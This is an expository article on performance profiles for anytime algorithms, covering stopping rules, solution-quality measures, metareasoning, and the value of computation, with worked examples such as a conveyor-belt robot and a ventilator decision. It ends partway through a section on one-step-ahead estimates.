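# Performance profiles as an agent's explicit model of its own capabilities

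## Anytime algorithms and the problem of when to stop thinking

A performance profile is a prediction of how good an algorithm's answer will be after a given amount of computation. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers introduced these profiles in the late 1980s for programs that have to act before they can finish computing. A program with a profile of its own algorithms has, in some sense, a model of its own competence, which it can use to decide when to stop computing and act on the answer it has. Today's language models face a similar decision, and they can forecast their own success even when nobody has built a profile for them.

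Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) describes an early example of the problem, in which a robot is stationed beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. Once an object clears the partition, the robot must classify it and react before it reaches the end of the belt. Analysing the image takes a lot of computation, and a longer analysis is more likely to classify the object correctly. But having the right answer too late is, in Dean and Boddy's phrase, "tantamount to not having it at all".

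No single running time suits every case, because the time available to analyze an object varies. It depends partly on how the robot has to react. If the robot only has to push a button that sends the object into a bin, it can spend nearly the whole interval on analysis. If it has to reach out and grasp the object, it has less time for analysis because the reach takes up part of the interval. The belt may also speed up or slow down with production, and several objects may have to share one processor.

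Many conventional algorithms have a single running time and produce nothing until they finish, a pattern that Dean and Boddy call one-shot improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has 2 seconds to classify each of half the objects on a belt and 6 seconds for each of the rest. A one-shot classifier that takes 4 seconds and is 95% accurate classifies 47.5% of all objects correctly, because it has no answer for the fast ones. A classifier that is 70% accurate after 2 seconds and 90% accurate after 6 classifies 80% correctly. If every object allowed 6 seconds, the one-shot classifier would do better, with 95% correct against 90%. Dean and Boddy grant that one-shot procedures do well where the available time varies little and other events seldom compete for attention.

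An anytime algorithm can return an answer after any amount of computation time, and its answers tend to improve with more time. Dean and Boddy, who coined the name, also wanted a program to be able to suspend and resume the algorithm with negligible overhead, so that the processor could switch between computations. Numerical analysts had long used methods that start from a rough value and refine it, and a search program that looks a few moves ahead can look further if it has the time. Zilberstein (1994) points out in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* that programmers had traditionally interrupted a computation because nobody needed its result any more, or because something more urgent had come up. With anytime algorithms, they could also interrupt it because the result was already good enough.

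Some anytime algorithms, which Zilberstein calls contract algorithms, must be given their running time before they start. A contract algorithm given 6 seconds may have no answer if it is stopped after 4. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any time and still return an answer. Contract algorithms are easier to write, and a general construction makes any of them interruptible while increasing the running time by only a small constant factor.

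Horvitz had proposed the same idea in 1987, a year before Dean and Boddy's paper, under the name "flexible computation". His paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, was concerned with medical decision systems, where an exact probability calculation can take longer than the time available to treat the patient. Horvitz wanted methods whose results gain value smoothly as computation increases and converge on the best attainable answer. He also noted that producing usable partial results adds overhead, so a flexible method typically takes longer to reach a complete solution than a method built only to finish. Dean and Boddy wrote that Horvitz's conclusions were compatible with theirs. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, went further and called the two models "essentially identical", though they kept the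 name "anytime".

The work of the 1980s turned an older principle, that an agent should account for the computation its decisions require, into something engineers could program. Hansen and Zilberstein trace the principle to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 that the real optimisation problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs". Horvitz credits the statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing rationality that ignores the resources used in reasoning from rationality that accounts for them.

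### Measuring the quality of an answer

Solution quality is a number that measures how good an answer is, which makes it possible to tell whether answers are improving. Zilberstein describes three ways of defining it. He advises against using one measure for every algorithm, since they approach the exact result in quite different ways.

*Certainty* is the probability that the answer is correct. It suits the conveyor belt, where a classification is either right or wrong and further analysis makes it more likely to be right.

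*Accuracy* is closeness to the exact answer. For example, a program might plan a round trip through fifty cities and keep shortening its route. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein define quality for such problems as the cost of the best possible solution divided by the cost of the current one. If the shortest possible route is 100 km, a 125 km route has a quality of 0.8.

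*Specificity* is the answer's level of detail, which increases over time while the answer remains correct. For example, a diagnostic program might first report an infection, then a bacterial infection, then the species of bacterium.

Accuracy is hard to measure while the program is still searching. The program can read off the length of its current route at any moment, but length alone does not show how good the route is. Hansen and Zilberstein explain that the shortest route may be 100 in one problem and 250 in another, so a route of length 250 could be optimal or two and a half times as long as necessary. Dividing by the optimum removes the ambiguity, but the program does not yet know the optimum. Often it can only estimate the route's quality or work with a bound on its error. Certainty is no easier to measure, since the robot cannot look up the right classification while it is still analysing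 the image. In either case the program needs outside information about how well the algorithm usually does, and a performance profile built from recorded runs is one way to supply it.

### The object level and the meta level

A separate computation has to decide when to stop an anytime algorithm. The object level is the computation that works on the problem, such as analyzing the image, and the meta level is the computation that decides how the object level should run. Metareasoning is reasoning at the meta level about which computations to carry out and for how long. In the experiments of Svegliato and colleagues, the two levels run as parallel processes. The object-level process improves a solution, while the meta-level process checks on it about every tenth of a second and may stop it.

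In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja place a ground level beneath reasoning. For the robot, this is the belt and the objects on it. Reasoning controls action at the ground level, and metareasoning controls the reasoning. They describe the basic decision in classical metareasoning as whether to act on the current plan or keep planning. They also warn that "metareasoning" has no agreed definition and that researchers stretch it to cover much of human self-reflection. Research on anytime algorithms needs only the narrower, classical sense.

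The meta level may have to decide where to think as well as when to stop. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a mobile robot that crosses a radioactive area and pauses to plan its path. Every second of planning in a contaminated spot adds to its exposure, so it does better to plan at length where radiation is low and then drive through the dangerous stretch without stopping. Their other example is an underwater vehicle that can plan only at the surface, because it sends its planning problems to a remote server by satellite.

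Metareasoning is itself computation, and as Budd and colleagues note, an agent does better without it if it takes more time than it saves. A further level could decide how long the meta level should run, but that level would need supervision too. Horvitz saw this regress and expected that designers would often have to end it with a limit they had found by experiment or simply assumed. Dean and Boddy treat scheduling time as negligible, which is reasonable for their robot as long as the number of predicted objects is small. It would not be reasonable for a meta level that tried to work out the exact value of every possible computation, because that problem is intractable in general. Much of the appeal of a profile is that somebody does the time-consuming work beforehand, leaving the meta level little to do at run time.

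### What a delay costs

To choose a stopping time, the meta level must trade answer quality against delay. A time-dependent utility function, U(q, t), gives the value of an answer of quality q delivered at time t. A deadline is a crude version in which the answer keeps its full value until a set time and has none afterwards. Zilberstein treats utility functions as a generalisation of deadlines because they also allow value to decline gradually.

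Researchers often assume that the function splits into two parts:

U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

U_I(q) is the intrinsic value of an answer of quality q, ignoring time, and U_C(t) is the cost of the time spent. A utility function of this form is called time-separable. Svegliato and colleagues, for example, use αq − e^(βt), where α sets how much quality matters and β sets how fast the cost of waiting grows. They chose α and β to keep the problem from being trivial. A sophisticated meta level would be no help if β were so large that the best policy was to stop at once, or so small that it was to let the algorithm finish.

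Separability is convenient, but it makes the substantive assumption that a minute's delay reduces utility by the same amount whatever answer the agent has. Horvitz's 1987 example doesn't fit this assumption. An automated system in an intensive-care unit is estimating the probability that a patient has some condition, and the decision on a costly or dangerous treatment depends on that estimate. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but Horvitz multiplies its value by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. If the factor drops from 1 to 0.9 in the first minute, the delay reduces the value by 2 units when the estimate is worth 20 and by 8 units when it is worth 80. A separable function would subtract the same amount, say 5 units, in both cases. The conveyor-belt deadline is also a discount factor. It stays at one until the object reaches the end of the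 belt and then falls to zero, so missing the object loses the full value of the answer.

Horvitz uses the example to show that urgency can change which method is best, as well as how long to run it. One method improves the estimate slowly at first but does better in the long run, while a second improves it quickly and then falls behind. With an ordinary discount rate, the first method is better. If the patient's oxygen drops to a critical level, the discount steepens and the second becomes better. If blood pressure collapses, the best choice may be a stored default rule that requires almost no computation. Horvitz's curves are qualitative sketches rather than measurements, but the reversal between the two methods only requires that their curves cross.

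### Language models and forecasts of success

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. It produces its output one token at a time, and many current models write out their working before they give an answer. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens the model may use for that working. It is roughly equivalent to the robot's computation time. A larger budget often helps, but it costs more money and takes longer. A user can also ask the model, before it begins, how likely it is to succeed. The probability it states is its in-advance confidence. This estimate requires no recorded runs, but it is often too high.

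The quality of such forecasts depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of tasks with a forecast of 0.7 should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

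Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks. If it forecasts 0.5 for every task, its forecasts are calibrated, but AUROC is 0.5 because every pairing of a solved task with a failed one is a tie. If it instead forecasts 0.9 for each task it goes on to solve and 0.8 for each task it goes on to fail, the solved task has the higher forecast in all 25 pairings, so AUROC is 1. But the model is now overconfident. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean forecast exceeds the success rate, which here is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35.

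A similar flat forecast is possible for the classifier on the conveyor belt. If the classifier was right about 70% of past objects after 2 seconds, then 0.7 is a sensible forecast for each new object. The forecast is calibrated as long as new objects resemble the old ones, but it doesn't help distinguish easy objects from hard ones.

Which fault is worse depends on whether anyone can correct it. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point, a failed attempt loses 1, and the model attempts a task only when its forecast is above 0.5. If it forecasts 0.5 for all ten tasks, it attempts none and scores 0. If it forecasts 0.9 for the five tasks it will solve and 0.8 for the five it will fail, it attempts all ten and also scores 0. But someone who has seen the model's record can raise the threshold to 0.85, so that it attempts only the five it will solve and scores 5. Changing the threshold can't improve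 the flat forecast's score, because the model would still attempt either all ten tasks or none.

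## What a performance profile is and how one is measured

The simplest performance profile gives one number for each running time. Other profiles also include the spread of likely results, the quality of the input or the progress of the current run, and these profiles take more data to measure.

The invented records below are enough to calculate an example of each kind. A route planner worked for three seconds on each of eight requests, using a coarse map for four and a detailed map for the other four. Quality is again the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the current route, here rounded to the nearest of three levels.

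| Run | Map | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coarse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | coarse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | coarse | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | coarse | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| E | detailed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| F | detailed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| G | detailed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H | detailed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An expected profile, Q(t), gives the average quality after t seconds. For this planner, it rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and then 0.75. Dean and Boddy coined the term "performance profile" for this kind, and most people still use the term that way.

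An interval profile gives a lower and an upper bound on quality instead of an average. After 2 seconds, the recorded qualities range from 0.5 to 0.9, so those are the bounds at that time. A ninth run could fall outside them, so guaranteeing a bound requires a proof about the algorithm.

A probabilistic profile gives the whole distribution of quality at each time. Hansen and Zilberstein write it as Pr(q_j | t), the probability of an answer of quality q_j after running for time t. After 2 seconds, the planner's quality is 0.5 with probability 1/4, 0.7 with probability 1/2 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. A planner that always reached exactly 0.7 would have the same expected quality, but it would be useless to someone who needed 0.9 and safer for someone who couldn't accept 0.5.

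A conditional profile, Pr(q_out | q_in, t), also accounts for the quality of the input. In the table, where the input is the map, the average quality after 2 seconds is 0.6 with a coarse map and 0.8 with a detailed one. The overall average of 0.7 doesn't show this difference. Zilberstein often uses a simpler version that gives only the expected output quality, with a separate curve for each input quality. Designers need conditional profiles when one algorithm's output is another's input, because time spent on the first affects how well the second can perform.

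A dynamic profile, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), gives the probability that a run whose answer now has quality q_i will have an answer of quality q_j after a further time Δt. For a Δt of one second, we can calculate it by counting the one-second steps in the table. Six steps begin at 0.5, and two of those end at 0.7, so the probability of that improvement is 1/3. Eight begin at 0.7, and four of those end at 0.9, which gives 1/2. If a new run is still at 0.5 after 2 seconds, the dynamic profile predicts an average quality of about 0.57 one second later (two thirds of 0.5 plus one third of 0.7). The expected profile predicts 0.75 because it doesn't take into account this run's low quality so far.

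The dynamic profile makes a Markov assumption, which here means that once a run's current quality is known, its earlier history doesn't help predict its future. The runs in the table violate this assumption. After 2 seconds, runs C, D, E and F all have a quality of 0.7, so the dynamic profile gives each of them the same even chance of improving. But C and D had just improved and then improved again, while E and F had already been at 0.7 for a second and stayed there.

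*Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control* (Larson and Sandholm, 2004) keeps the history by storing the profile as a tree. Each node is an answer at a particular time, and each branch carries the probability of moving from one node to the next, so two runs with the same quality can be at different nodes and have different chances of improving. A node can also hold other features of the answer. In scheduling, for example, the slack in a schedule often indicates how much it can still improve. But each prediction rests on fewer runs. A tree built from the table above would give a probability of 1 that a planner that had climbed from 0.5 to 0.7 would go on to 0.9, based on two runs.

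All of these dynamic predictions require the meta level to measure the current quality of the answer, or at least some useful feature of it. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes relax that requirement with contextual performance profiles, which predict the value of a planner's current solution from the time spent, the state of the planner's internal parameters and the difficulty of the problem.

### Recording runs

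To measure a profile, someone collects sample problems, runs the algorithm on each one and records the quality of its answer at a series of times. These (time, quality) points make up the algorithm's quality map.

Zilberstein's 1996 article *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* gives a standard example, an algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The algorithm starts with some tour and repeatedly picks two of its links at random. If removing them and reconnecting the tour the other way would make it shorter, the algorithm keeps the change. Zilberstein ran this on many randomly generated problems with 50 cities and plotted how much the tour had shrunk, as a percentage of its original length, against running time. Averaging the points at each time gives the expected profile.

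Grass and Zilberstein (1995) automated the procedure in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*. The programmer supplies the algorithm, a function that generates sample problems, and a function that scores answers. The system first solves a few problems to estimate how long the algorithm usually takes, which determines the range and resolution of the table. It then generates a large number of problems, runs the algorithm on them in small time increments, and records the quality of the answer after each increment. For a conditional profile, it repeats this process with inputs of different quality.

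One of their examples is quick-sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen value. They ran it 200 times on lists of 200 items and stored the results in a table with 20 time intervals and 20 quality levels. Those 400 counts are enough to show the distribution of quality at any time.

The score was the percentage of neighbouring pairs in the right order. It is quick to compute, and a shuffled list scores about 50, but it can be badly misleading. A list with the numbers 101 to 200 in order, followed by 1 to 100 in order, has only one neighbouring pair wrong, so it scores over 99 although every number is a hundred places from where it belongs. Grass and Zilberstein warn that the choice of quality measure greatly affects how accurate and useful a profile is. They also warn against very elaborate measures, which may take too long to compute while the algorithm is running.

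A run that finishes early should be counted at its final quality at all later times. Otherwise the later averages would cover only the problems that took longest.

The number of runs limits how fine the table can be. If the true probability of some result is one half, an estimate from 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and an estimate from ten runs about 16. Larson and Sandholm recorded 1,000 runs of a program that plans delivery routes and divided them into 1,943 time steps and 551 quality levels, which left fewer than two runs per level on average at each time step. For a factory-scheduling program, they recorded 10,000 runs and used 750 levels, or about 13 runs per level. Trees divide the data further, and the routing tree had 551^1943 possible paths. They stored only the paths that some run had followed, which kept the tree below two million branches.

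### Fitting a curve

A formula takes less space than a table and smooths out the accidents of a small sample. Boddy and Dean used this one for a program that improves tours:

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, and the constant λ sets how fast. The shortfall, 1 − Q(t), shrinks by the same proportion over any two equal periods. If quality is 0.5 after 2 seconds, λ is about 0.35 per second, and the formula predicts 0.75 after 4 seconds and 0.875 after 6. Fitting the curve to a set of runs means choosing the λ that brings the curve closest to the recorded points.

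For some algorithms, a profile of this shape can be derived mathematically, without running the algorithm. Boddy and Dean, in *Approximation Algorithms for Planning and Control*, describe a test for whether a large number is prime. If the number is not prime, about half of the smaller numbers are "witnesses", any one of which proves that it has factors. The algorithm tries smaller numbers at random. The chance that it has found a witness after k tries is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is the formula above with λ = ln 2 and time counted in tries.

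A measured algorithm may not fit the formula. The route planner in the table averaged 0.6 after 1 second. The formula's curve through that point reaches 0.84 after 2 seconds and 0.94 after 3, but the recorded averages were 0.7 and 0.75. The formula always approaches 1, while many improvement algorithms get stuck before they reach the best possible answer. The formula fits these algorithms better if 1 stands for the best result that the algorithm itself usually reaches. A table has no built-in shape, which is one reason to prefer it when there are enough runs to fill it.

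### Measurements for a robot courier

In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (1989), Boddy and Dean measured profiles for a robot that delivers parcels around a city. The robot can use planning time to improve the order of its stops or to find a path from one stop to the next. Boddy and Dean could not know how the two planning algorithms would behave without running them, so they built a simulated grid world to gather statistics. The robot moves one step at a time to any of the four neighbouring locations, and each location has a 20% chance of containing an obstacle.

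The robot can travel without a planned path by heading towards its destination and working its way around obstacles. In the simulations, this took about three times as long as covering the same distance without obstacles. A complete planned path was on average only 1.07 times the distance to the destination, and the search examined about 1.1 locations per unit of distance to find it. The search builds the path outwards from the start, so the robot can interrupt it and use the part that is ready. The expected length of that part grows linearly with planning time.

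Boddy and Dean rounded 1.07 down to 1 for their analysis. Suppose, with invented speeds, that the next stop is 20 steps away, the robot takes one step per second, and the planner needs half a second to add each step to the path. The trip takes 60 seconds without a path and 20 with a complete one. Planning the whole path takes 10 seconds and saves 40, so each second of planning saves 4 seconds of travel. The profile rises in a straight line until the path is complete, then stays flat because more planning saves nothing.

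This profile measures quality by the travel time saved in the robot's world, rather than by a score for the path alone. Boddy and Dean allow a profile to track any characteristic of an algorithm's results that matters, and one algorithm can have several profiles for different characteristics.

An algorithm much like the one in Zilberstein's example ordered the stops by exchanging pairs of links. When it ran to completion, its tours averaged within 2% of the optimal length. Earlier studies of such algorithms on large tours of 100 cities had found a gap of about 8%. The expected tour length falls throughout the run, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

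To predict the gain from improving a tour, the robot also needs a rough estimate of the shortest possible tour's length. Boddy and Dean based this estimate on the number of stops and the average distance between them. For tours of 10 to 15 stops, it had a standard deviation of about 10%, several times the 2% gap left when the algorithm finishes. The estimate was good enough for planning how much time to spend on a typical tour, but the robot couldn't use it to tell whether a particular tour was already close to optimal. Boddy and Dean accept some error as unavoidable, because a robot that could quickly calculate the exact answer wouldn't need an anytime algorithm.

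### What makes an algorithm predictable

Anyone can build a profile by recording runs of any program, but it may be too vague to help. Zilberstein's 1996 article lists several properties that make an anytime algorithm easier to control, and four of them directly concern the algorithm's profile.

Quality is recognizable if the program can quickly determine how good its current answer is while it is running. The percentage by which a tour has shrunk is recognizable because it requires only the original and current lengths, whereas closeness to the optimum usually isn't. But the percentage reduction depends on the starting tour. If the shortest tour is 100 km, a 125 km tour is 25% longer than the shortest regardless of where the program started, yet it counts as a reduction of 37.5% from a 200 km start and about 17% from a 150 km start.

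Monotonicity means that quality never falls with more time or a better input. A program with recognizable quality can guarantee that more time never lowers quality by saving and returning the best answer so far. The classifier on the conveyor belt cannot do this because it cannot check whether its current answer is right. More analysis may change a correct classification of one object to a wrong one, even while the proportion of correct classifications over all objects keeps rising.

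Consistency means that similar inputs and running times lead to results of similar quality, so the distribution of quality is narrow. The same algorithm can be more consistent on some inputs than on others. Grass and Zilberstein profiled a program that selects compatible jobs from a list sorted by finishing time, and tested it on lists that an earlier step had sorted to varying degrees. The quality of the selection after a given time was fairly predictable when the list was well sorted, but the distribution was much broader when it was badly sorted, so the average was less informative about any single run.

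Diminishing returns means that improvements are largest early on. Larson and Sandholm's delivery-route runs clearly follow this pattern. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* points out two common exceptions. Many algorithms begin with a setup phase in which nothing improves. And an algorithm that has run out of improvements from exchanging two links at a time may switch to exchanging three and start improving again. A flat stretch in the middle of a profile can cause a stopping rule that looks only one step ahead to stop too early.

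### The reference distribution

Russell and Zilberstein warned that a performance profile is valid only for a particular distribution of inputs. This reference distribution is the population of problems on which the profile was measured. The statement "This algorithm reaches a quality of 0.7 in 2 seconds" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which problems it refers to.

The courier's path-planning profile depends on its environment. If the grid had no obstacles, a robot that simply headed for its destination would already be taking a shortest path, so planning would save no travel time. The path-planning algorithm would be the same, but its profile would be a flat line at zero. Boddy and Dean remark that the environment determines the profiles and, to a lesser extent, the choice of algorithms.

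The choice of sample problems determines what the profile describes. Grass and Zilberstein ask programmers to generate cases like those the algorithm will be used on. Larson and Sandholm took their routing problems from the records of a real dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. They set aside 90 deliveries for testing and built each training problem by drawing 60 at random from the other 210. Testing on separate deliveries guards against a profile that merely fits the training problems, but the profile may still be inaccurate for a dispatch centre in another city, where the distances and loads may be quite different.

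A conditional profile removes part of this dependence. In the invented table, half of the requests came with a coarse map. If that share rose to three quarters, the expected quality after 2 seconds would fall from 0.7 to 0.65, making the old expected profile wrong. The conditional profile, with 0.6 for coarse maps and 0.8 for detailed ones, would become wrong only if something else changed, such as the length of the trips. Conitzer and Sandholm observe that every problem has its own profile, and that pooled statistics are a substitute for it. A designer can get closer to the individual problem's profile by conditioning on more of the problem's features, until there are too few recorded runs for each combination of features.

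A performance profile also depends on the computer used to measure it. Grass and Zilberstein's quick-sort profile is in milliseconds on a 1995 machine, and a faster processor would shorten those times. Counting steps instead of seconds avoids this problem, but the agent then has to know how long a step takes.

### Worst-case analysis and two similar measures

Computer scientists more often describe an algorithm by its worst-case complexity, which limits how fast its running time can grow with the size of the problem, whatever the input. This guarantee needs no reference distribution, but it usually concerns the time needed to finish, and it can be far from typical performance. For example, 2-Opt improves a tour by exchanging two links at a time, and on specially constructed problems the number of improvements it makes before it gets stuck can grow exponentially with the number of cities.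 On realistic problems, according to *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP*, the number usually grows more slowly than the square of the number of cities, and the final tour is within a few per cent of the best one. Even an algorithm with a good worst-case result can be too slow in practice. Boddy and Dean mention shortest-path problems whose exact algorithms are efficient by the standards of complexity theory but too slow to control a machine in real time.

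A run-time distribution gives the probability that the algorithm has reached a chosen quality by time t. In the table, the planner reached a quality of 0.9 within 2 seconds in a quarter of the runs and within 3 seconds in half of them. If quality never falls during a run, this probability is the sum of the probabilities that the full probabilistic profile gives at time t for all quality levels at or above the chosen one. The expected profile doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.

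"Performance profile" is also the name of an unrelated plot that Dolan and Moré proposed in 2002 to compare optimization programs on a set of test problems. For each problem, they divide a program's running time by that of the fastest program. The plot shows, for each ratio τ, the fraction of problems on which the program's ratio is at most τ. A program with a value of 0.8 at τ = 2 solved 80% of the problems in at most twice the best time. Its curve can change when someone adds a faster competitor, even though the program is the same. The plot is useful for choosing software, but an agent cannot use it to predict how good an answer will be after another second.

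### Algorithms that produce nothing until they finish

A one-shot algorithm has a performance profile too. Boddy and Dean note that almost any algorithm becomes an anytime algorithm in a trivial sense if a second program runs it and returns a default answer when someone interrupts before it finishes. The profile is a single step. If a default answer counts as worthless, the classifier that takes 4 seconds and is 95% accurate has a quality of 0 until 4 seconds and 0.95 from then on.

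Now suppose the time it needs varies from image to image and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 6 seconds. The expected profile is then a straight line from 0 at 2 seconds to 0.95 at 6. An algorithm that steadily improves its answer could have the same profile, but here no run ever holds a partial result. The value of 0.475 at 4 seconds is an average over the half of the runs that have finished and the half that have no answer yet. The curve is the run-time distribution multiplied by 0.95. A probabilistic profile over the two possible states, finished and unfinished, shows the difference.

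A dynamic profile that depends only on current quality also predicts badly here. Every unfinished run has a quality of 0, so the profile makes the same prediction for all of them, even though their chances of finishing depend on how long they have been running. A run that is unfinished after 2 seconds has a 1 in 4 chance of finishing within the next second, while one that is unfinished after 5 seconds is certain to.

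## Using a profile to decide when to stop

The simplest way to use a profile is to choose a running time before the algorithm starts and keep to it. Hansen and Zilberstein call this a fixed allocation.

Suppose the profile is the curve Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), one unit of quality is worth one unit of utility, and each second costs c. An agent that stops after t seconds gets

U(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) − ct

Quality improves at the rate λe^(−λt), which keeps falling, while the cost grows at the constant rate c. The agent should stop when the two rates are equal. Solving λe^(−λt) = c gives

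t* = ln(λ/c) / λ

With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop after 2.30 seconds. By then quality is 0.90 and the delay penalty is 0.23, which leaves a utility of 0.67. Stopping after 1 second would give 0.53, and stopping after 4 would give 0.58. Smaller timing errors reduce utility much less, since 2 seconds gives 0.66 and 3 seconds gives 0.65.

At the best stopping time, quality is 1 − c/λ. If λ is no greater than c, the algorithm never improves fast enough to make up for the delay, and the agent should act without running it. A slow algorithm may deserve more time than a fast one, but a very slow one may not. With the same delay penalty of 0.1 per second, the best running time is 1.5 seconds for λ = 2 and 3.5 seconds for λ = 0.2, but it falls back to 1.5 seconds for λ = 0.12, when the algorithm is hardly worth running.

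If quality varies from run to run, the agent should choose the time with the highest expected utility:

t* = argmax_t Σ_i Pr(q_i | t) U(q_i, t)

This formula uses the probabilistic profile because the average quality may not be enough to decide when to stop. The invented route planner had an average quality of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. If value is proportional to quality and each second reduces the value by 0.07, the best time to stop is after 2 seconds. If a route is instead worth 1 when its quality reaches 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the best time to stop is after 3 seconds, because the chance of reaching 0.9 rises from a quarter to a half in the last second.

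Zilberstein proved that a fixed allocation is optimal when the profile is fixed and the domain has predictable utility. Predictable utility means that the agent can work out from the current state of the world what an answer of any quality will be worth at any future time. Under these conditions, nothing that happens during the run can change the calculation. The agent only has to predict what affects an answer's worth. If that worth depends on traffic density, for example, the agent needs to predict the density but not the position of every car.

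According to Zilberstein, utility is unpredictable in intensive care, stock trading and highway driving because events can change the situation at any moment. Most algorithms also progress faster on some problems than on others. In either case, an agent can gain by watching what happens and reconsidering when to stop.

### The value of further computation

At any point during a run, the agent can compare acting now with computing further. The value of further computation is the expected utility of acting after it, including the effect of the delay, minus the utility of acting on the current answer. The agent should stop when no amount of further computation has a positive value.

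Horvitz set out the idea in 1987 under the name "comprehensive value". In his intensive-care example, this value rises to a peak and then declines, even though the probability estimate is still getting more precise. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) uses "expected value of computation" for the gain before subtracting the loss from delay, and adds "net" for what remains afterwards.

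Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a closely related definition for agents that must also choose which computation to do next. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) states it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation "and continuing optimally", minus the cost of the whole sequence. This includes the benefit of any later computations that the first one makes worthwhile. It is the right quantity, but calculating it requires considering every way the rest of the run might go.

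### Whether to use a ventilator

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) uses the value of computation to study when a medical program should stop calculating and recommend a treatment. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and the program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, she may take a long time to wean off it and could catch pneumonia in the meantime. If she needs one and doesn't get it, she may go into cardiac arrest.

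The right choice depends on the probability of respiratory failure, p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcomes have these utilities:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 60 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

The expected utility is 60 + 20p with the ventilator and 100 − 100p without it. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the program should recommend the ventilator only if p is above 1/3. Horvitz and colleagues call this threshold p*. It rises over time because treatment does less good the longer a patient has been in failure. If the utility of ventilating a patient in failure dropped from 80 to 50, the threshold would rise to 0.44.

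The program estimates p with a belief network, a graph of medical variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them. Horvitz and colleagues used bounded conditioning, an anytime method that splits the calculation into simpler subproblems and solves the most probable ones first. At every stage, it gives an upper and a lower bound on the exact value of p. If the bounds are 0.4 and 0.8 and the threshold is 1/3, the program should recommend the ventilator at once, because no further calculation could change the recommendation.

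If the threshold lies between the bounds, more calculation may be useful. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 1, with every value between them equally likely. If the program has to act now, it should use the average, 0.5, and recommend the ventilator, for an expected utility of 70. If it could learn the final value of p instantly, it would sometimes recommend against the ventilator, and its expected utility would be 76.7. Horvitz and colleagues call this difference, here 6.7, the expected value of perfect computation. A calculation can't be worthwhile if the delay lowers expected utility by more than this.

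They tested the method on several random networks and on ALARM, a network of 37 intensive-care variables. One way of dividing the ALARM calculation produced 144 subproblems. They entered single pieces of evidence and recorded how the bounds converged. The gap between the bounds shrank roughly as e^(−kt), and in a typical case it halved about every 36 seconds on a 17 MHz computer. If quality is defined as one minus the gap, this is the same curve as in the fixed-allocation example. Each subproblem took about 12 seconds, so solving all 144 would take nearly half an hour, but the gap was down to a quarter after 72 seconds.

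In sample cases with estimated utilities, Horvitz and colleagues found that the calculation could cross the decision threshold well before it finished, and that the method could deliver a large fraction of the value of perfect computation long before the exact answer was ready. They called these results preliminary, and a few sample cases can't establish how often an early recommendation would match the final one.

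Horvitz and Klein later applied the approach to theorem proving, where the partial answer is a probability that the conclusion is valid. Their prover tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by searching for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it searches the whole space and finds none, the conclusion follows. If it has searched only part of the space and found none, that is evidence that the conclusion follows, but not proof. Suppose half of the submitted conclusions are valid, and the search gets halfway without finding a counterexample for 20% of the invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, a conclusion that survives half the search is valid with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.83. Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on many random problems to measure how often the search gets that far when the conclusion is invalid. An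 agent with this record can decide whether to act on the probability or wait for a proof.

### Looking one step ahead

Agents often use a myopic estimate of the value of computation, which assumes that the next step will be the last. Hansen and Zilberstein write it as

MEVC(Δt) = Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) U(q_j, t + Δt) − U(q_i, t)

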